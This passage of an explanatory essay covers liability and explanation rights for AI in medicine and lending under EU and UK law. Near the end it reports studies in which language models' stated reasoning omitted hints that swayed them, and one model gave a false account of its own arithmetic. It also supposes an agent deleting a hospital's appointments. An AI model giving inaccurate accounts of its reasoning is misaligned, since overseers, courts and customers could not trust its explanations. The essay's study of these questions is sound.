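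Soyer and Tettenborn, two law professors at Swansea, would go further and make liability strict for death and injury caused by AI. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* gives the usual arguments for and against this. Patients would not need access to technical evidence to prove fault, which is an advantage when the system is opaque, but producers would have to pay for harm they had no fair opportunity to avoid. That objection seems weak by itself, since producers of blood and drugs already face some liability of this kind and can insure against it.

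A better objection is that the patient was ill before the system analysed her scan. When a car hits a healthy pedestrian, the harm it did is obvious. When a scan reader misses a tumour, we have to ask what would have happened otherwise, since perhaps a radiologist would have missed it too. If the law compensated patients for every tumour a machine missed but only for those a doctor missed carelessly, a hospital might keep using doctors even where the machine was better. Compensating patients whether a machine or a doctor missed the tumour could fix that, but it would be a much more expensive reform, covering medical compensation generally.

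### The new European rules and the British review

Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that the EU's Directive 2024/2853 widens product liability by extending the definition of a product to software, updates and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market after that date, so earlier systems stay under the old rules.

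The directive removes several of the difficulties described above. Whether software comes on a disk or over the internet no longer matters. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability by pointing to the date of supply if the defect came from software or an update under its control. Private individuals can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data.

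It also changes the rules of evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The presumption for technically complex cases would help claimants less in England, where the ordinary standard of proof is already "more likely than not", than in countries where judges expect something closer to certainty.

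A missed tumour within the normal error rate would still not be a defect. The directive also doesn't help the person refused a loan, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, including claims against users such as banks and hospitals. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

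Britain is no longer bound to follow the EU directive, but the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 Act. It was already worried that the Act had failed in practice, and Freshfields quote its concern that people had found it "difficult" to bring successful claims. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Commission said that insurers were among those asking for reform and that a clear regime lets them price the risks of new technology. The review covers the development risks defence, the ten-year limit and whether AI makes a defect too hard to prove (Wiggin, *Product liability Law Commission publishes terms of reference for wide ranging review*). Baker McKenzie (2026) saw the influence of the EU directive in these terms but warned that Britain might not copy it.

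The two are now close, at least on the definition of a product. In its consultation paper *Product liability* of 8 October 2026, the Law Commission provisionally proposed including software and AI systems in that definition, even when suppliers deliver them digitally. That would end the distinction between the scanner with a built-in network and the online subscription. The change alone would not settle how many tumours a system that reads scans may miss before it counts as defective.

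The government may also look at some financial losses. In *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, Martin (2026) reports that the government promised in its 28 October budget to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, and to build on the Law Commission's work. The government hasn't said whether this would give victims a right to sue.

The consultation on product liability closes on 14 January 2027, and Osborne Clarke expected the final report that October. Parliament would then have to legislate, and would probably apply any new rules only to products supplied afterwards. For now, a patient whose hospital subscribes to an online scan reader has to rely mainly on negligence.

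## When should a learning system have to explain its decisions?

The producer and the hospital hold most of the evidence about the missed tumour. As part of their answer, the researchers called for transparency in high-risk systems. Reed set out the details on his own in 2018. He said producers should supply the explanations, distinguished two kinds, and specified when the law should require each.

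### Explaining before and explaining afterwards

A producer gives an ex ante explanation before anyone uses the system. It describes how the system will reach its decisions, so that a regulator or a hospital can object in time. An ex post explanation comes after the event and accounts for one decision, such as a report that a patient's scan was normal. Reed calls these ex ante and ex post transparency.

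Reed thinks an ex post explanation is enough when the main aim is to compensate people for wrong decisions, and that analysts can often produce one by studying how the system operated. He thinks regulators should demand an ex ante explanation only where a system puts fundamental rights at risk or where society needs reassurance that the technology is safe. He limits the requirement to these cases because ex ante explanations are harder to give, and requiring them can limit the use of some technologies, including neural networks.

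If the law requires an ex ante explanation and a producer can't give one, it has to keep the system off the market for that use or build a simpler one. If nobody can explain a decision afterwards, the patient's claim still goes ahead, and the judge decides it on the available evidence. A producer that kept no logs may have doubts about the facts resolved against it, as the employer did in *Keefe*.

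How detailed an explanation should be depends on who needs it and why. Buiten (2019), in *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, cites Reed for this point and applies it to litigation. A court trying a negligence claim needs to know which factors influenced the decision and where the system might be biased. The code would not help most judges, and even with a good explanation, the injured person would be at a disadvantage against the experts who built the system.

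Buiten also points out that explanation can't always be left until afterwards, because a network, unlike a human witness questioned by a barrister, can't elaborate on its output unless engineers have prepared for that. Somebody therefore has to decide what the system will record before it goes into use. Reed's two kinds of explanation are connected, because an ex post explanation may be impossible if the producer made no provision for one.

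### The asthma patients and the glider pilots

Reed used two contrasting cases to show when opacity matters. The first is a pneumonia study from the 1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They trained several kinds of model on patients' records. The best neural network scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

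Another model in the project learned readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, but doctors knew it would be a dangerous guide to treatment. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

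The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had presumably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. They judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression despite its lower score.

Ordinary testing would probably not have caught the mistake. Engineers test a model on records they held back from training, and the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care and survived, so the network's dangerous predictions would have counted as correct. An ex post explanation would have come only after hospitals had sent asthmatics home, which is a strong reason to require one in advance.

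Caruana and colleagues also weaken the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. They built a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, such as age or blood pressure, and from some pairs of factors. A doctor can see each contribution as a graph. On 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model scored about 0.86, slightly better than random forests, an established method whose results are much harder to read. It found the asthma pattern again and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. Doctors could remove or redraw the graphs that made no medical sense. But the model used a table of 46 facts about each patient. A scan consists of perhaps millions of points of light and dark, and no single point means anything a doctor could check on a graph.

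The paper's second case is FLARM, a collision-warning device for gliders and other light aircraft. Each device works out its position by satellite, predicts the aircraft's path and broadcasts it by radio. It also receives the predicted paths of nearby aircraft and warns the pilot if one comes too close to its own. Pilots rely on these warnings without knowing exactly how the device calculates them, because the manufacturer keeps the method secret.

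This opacity is more acceptable because the pilot still has to look out of the cockpit, and a false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary turn. Many of the devices also record the flight, so investigators can compare the warnings with what the aircraft did.

FLARM is a poor test of what to do about neural networks, though. From the manufacturer's public descriptions, it seems to be a conventional program that engineers wrote, with its workings hidden only by commercial secrecy. Judges already know how to handle trade secrets. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose the method, and an expert could then read it. The same order against the producer of a neural network that reads scans would yield millions of numbers that even the network's owners may not understand.

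### The case for "masterly inactivity"

Reed's advice to governments in 2018 was "masterly inactivity". Existing law makes particular people responsible for harm, and courts can usually apply it to a learning system if somebody explains how the system reached its decision. Legislators should therefore fix specific gaps as they appear and leave a general AI statute until they know more. Olhede and Wolfe (2018), in *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, which introduces the journal issue containing Reed's article, say he prefers small legal changes to the greater risk of quickly creating a large new code.

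The argument depends on producers supplying explanations, and they have little reason to do so voluntarily. A claimant can use a court order to get documents, but first she needs a lawyer, an expert and enough evidence to start a claim. Many people with small losses, such as a refused loan, will never get that far. They would get no explanation unless a statute gave them a right to one.

In April 2018, a few months before Reed's article appeared, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took a much stricter view than Reed of which systems should have to explain their decisions. In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, it said it was unacceptable to deploy any system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks.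 It agreed with Reed about a general statute, as it thought blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage.

The committee's test and Reed's test may differ less than they seem to in the case of the scan reader. The committee's test would keep the system out of hospitals until somebody could explain its decisions. Reed's might do the same, because patients surely need reassurance that such a system is safe. The result depends on what counts as reassurance. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they had good evidence that it worked. A careful trial could similarly show that a scan reader finds more tumours than radiologists do.

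Matthew Lavy made a similar argument in his 2017 article for the Society for Computers and Law. His example was software that sorts documents for a lawsuit. Lawyers first label a sample of documents as relevant or not, the software learns from the labels and sorts the rest, and the lawyers check samples of its work until they rarely need to correct it. They can't say why it classified a given document as it did, but they can show that it sorts well. Lavy pointed out that it is no easier to inspect the reasoning of a large team of paralegals. He thought professionals using such tools should decide how much confidence they need and check accordingly, more thoroughly where mistakes would be more serious.

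That is sound advice for sorting documents, where a lawyer can look at the sample and see whether the software was right. It fails in a case like the pneumonia study, because checking predictions against old records doesn't reveal what will happen once doctors change their treatment in response. A hospital would need a trial on new patients or a model that doctors could read, and preferably both.

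The EU decided against waiting and adopted a general AI Act in 2024. It bans a few uses, puts detailed duties on high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. Some of the high-risk duties would provide what Reed's approach needs, since these systems must automatically log events, and their producers must give users enough information to interpret the output. Producers and users must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. That is very short for our patient, whose tumour might be discovered a year later. In England she normally has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, that she had a claim.

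### Can an expert rerun the decision?

Reed suggested that a producer could log the data used in a decision and run it through the system again to reproduce the result. The patient's expert could then see the decision repeated, which isn't possible with a human radiologist, who can't look at the scan again as if for the first time.

To do a rerun, the expert needs the scan, the same version of the network with the settings it had on that day, and the same software for preparing the image. If the system has kept learning since then, or the producer has replaced it without keeping a copy, the expert will be testing a different system. The hospital's contract should therefore require the producer to keep old versions.

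With all that in place, a scan reader should give almost the same result each time. Suppose it flags any scan it scores above 0.5, and it gave this one 0.31. Rounding differences between computers might change the later decimal places, but they are very unlikely to raise the score above 0.5.

The large language models behind chatbots and AI agents are less predictable. They produce text one small piece at a time, and many systems choose each piece partly at random. Engineers can switch off the randomness, but the answers may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The first 102 pieces of text were the same in every answer. After that, some gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York,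 and others as New York City.

He and colleagues traced the differences to how busy the server was. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally this changes the next word, and then everything after it can change too. When they rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. Producers can therefore make decisions reproducible if they accept a slower model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the type and number of chips also mattered. Such changes moved one reasoning model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points, even with the randomness off.

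The difficulty is greater for an AI agent, because its input includes web pages, messages and replies from other software, which may have changed by the time of the trial. An investigator needs a log of everything the agent received and did at each step. If reruns give different results, that log is the only reliable record of what happened. The variation can still be evidence that the producer was careless, for example if the agent deletes a hospital's appointments in 8 out of 100 runs with the same instructions and the producer never ran it more than once.

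To explain a decision rather than just reproduce it, the expert has to change the input and see what happens. If a bank's system refuses a loan, the expert can raise the applicant's income by £2,000, then restore it and change only the postcode. If the new income makes no difference but the new postcode gets the loan approved, the postcode mattered, and the applicant's lawyer may suspect racial discrimination. Buiten recommends this kind of test for discrimination claims, because a system can infer someone's ethnicity from other facts even if nobody told it. Buiten also suggests easing the claimant's burden of proof. In some American employment cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex are enough to make the employer justify it.

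The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also relies on experts who experiment on the system. This seems the right approach for a negligence claim, although few patients could afford to have their scans tested on a retrained version.

Asking the system for an explanation would be much cheaper. Language models can write out their reasoning in plain English, and a bank could send that to a customer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested how far people can trust such reasoning. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

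*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of its network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the correct answer, 95, the model gave a false explanation, describing the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one.

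Newer models have replaced all of these and may have different figures. Even if the figures were much better, a court would still be unable to tell from a plausible account of the reasoning whether it was true. Judges should treat a model's stated reasons as a lead for the expert to test. People also invent respectable reasons for what they have done, as Buiten notes, but a barrister can cross-examine them.

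In *Non-asimov explanations regulating AI through transparency*, Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) later argued that technologists must find ways to tell stories that the law can use, and that lawyers must accept unfamiliar kinds of stories about fairness and reasonableness. A radiologist might explain that she was tired and missed a shadow near the rib. The producer of a machine learning system might explain that it missed 5 tumours in 100 in testing and 15 in 100 on the hospital's scanner, and that nobody checked the difference. A judge could use that explanation to decide whether the producer took reasonable care, even though it doesn't describe the inside of the network.

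### Rights to an explanation in 2026

People in the EU have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in February 2025 made that right much clearer. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people subject to automated decisions. The court ruled that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data.

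The Court said that sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. An expert can get that kind of answer by altering the inputs. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

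Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to ask the user of a high-risk system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. A person has this right if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the privacy rule, it can apply even if a human made the final decision. It covers most of the uses in one list in the Act, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and some public benefits. A scan reader is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so Article 86 would not help our patient even if she lived in the EU.

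It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the main rules for the listed high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for systems in products such as medical devices until August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, but it depends on them to define which systems are high-risk. A bank asked for an explanation now could therefore argue that it doesn't have to give one until December 2027.

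Britain has made it easier to automate decisions. Under the old rules, an organisation could make a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement only if the person had explicitly consented, the decision was necessary for a contract with them, or the law authorised it. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that restriction for most personal data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and have a human intervene. People can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts don't have to follow the ruling in CK's case, but they may take it into account.

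The loan applicant in London therefore has a right to some explanation and to have a person review the refusal. These rights would not apply if a bank employee had properly considered the application and used the system's score as one factor. The human involvement has to be meaningful, so a bank can't avoid these rights by having someone approve every refusal without reading it.

The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. A hospital that sends a patient home on a machine's report alone probably needs her explicit consent or specific legal authority, so the hospital in our example may have broken data protection law as well as being careless. Health care providers in England also have a statutory duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about serious safety incidents and give a true account of what they know. The duty doesn't cover facts the hospital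 has no means of finding out, so if it bought the scan reader without securing access to the logs, it may have very little to tell the patient.
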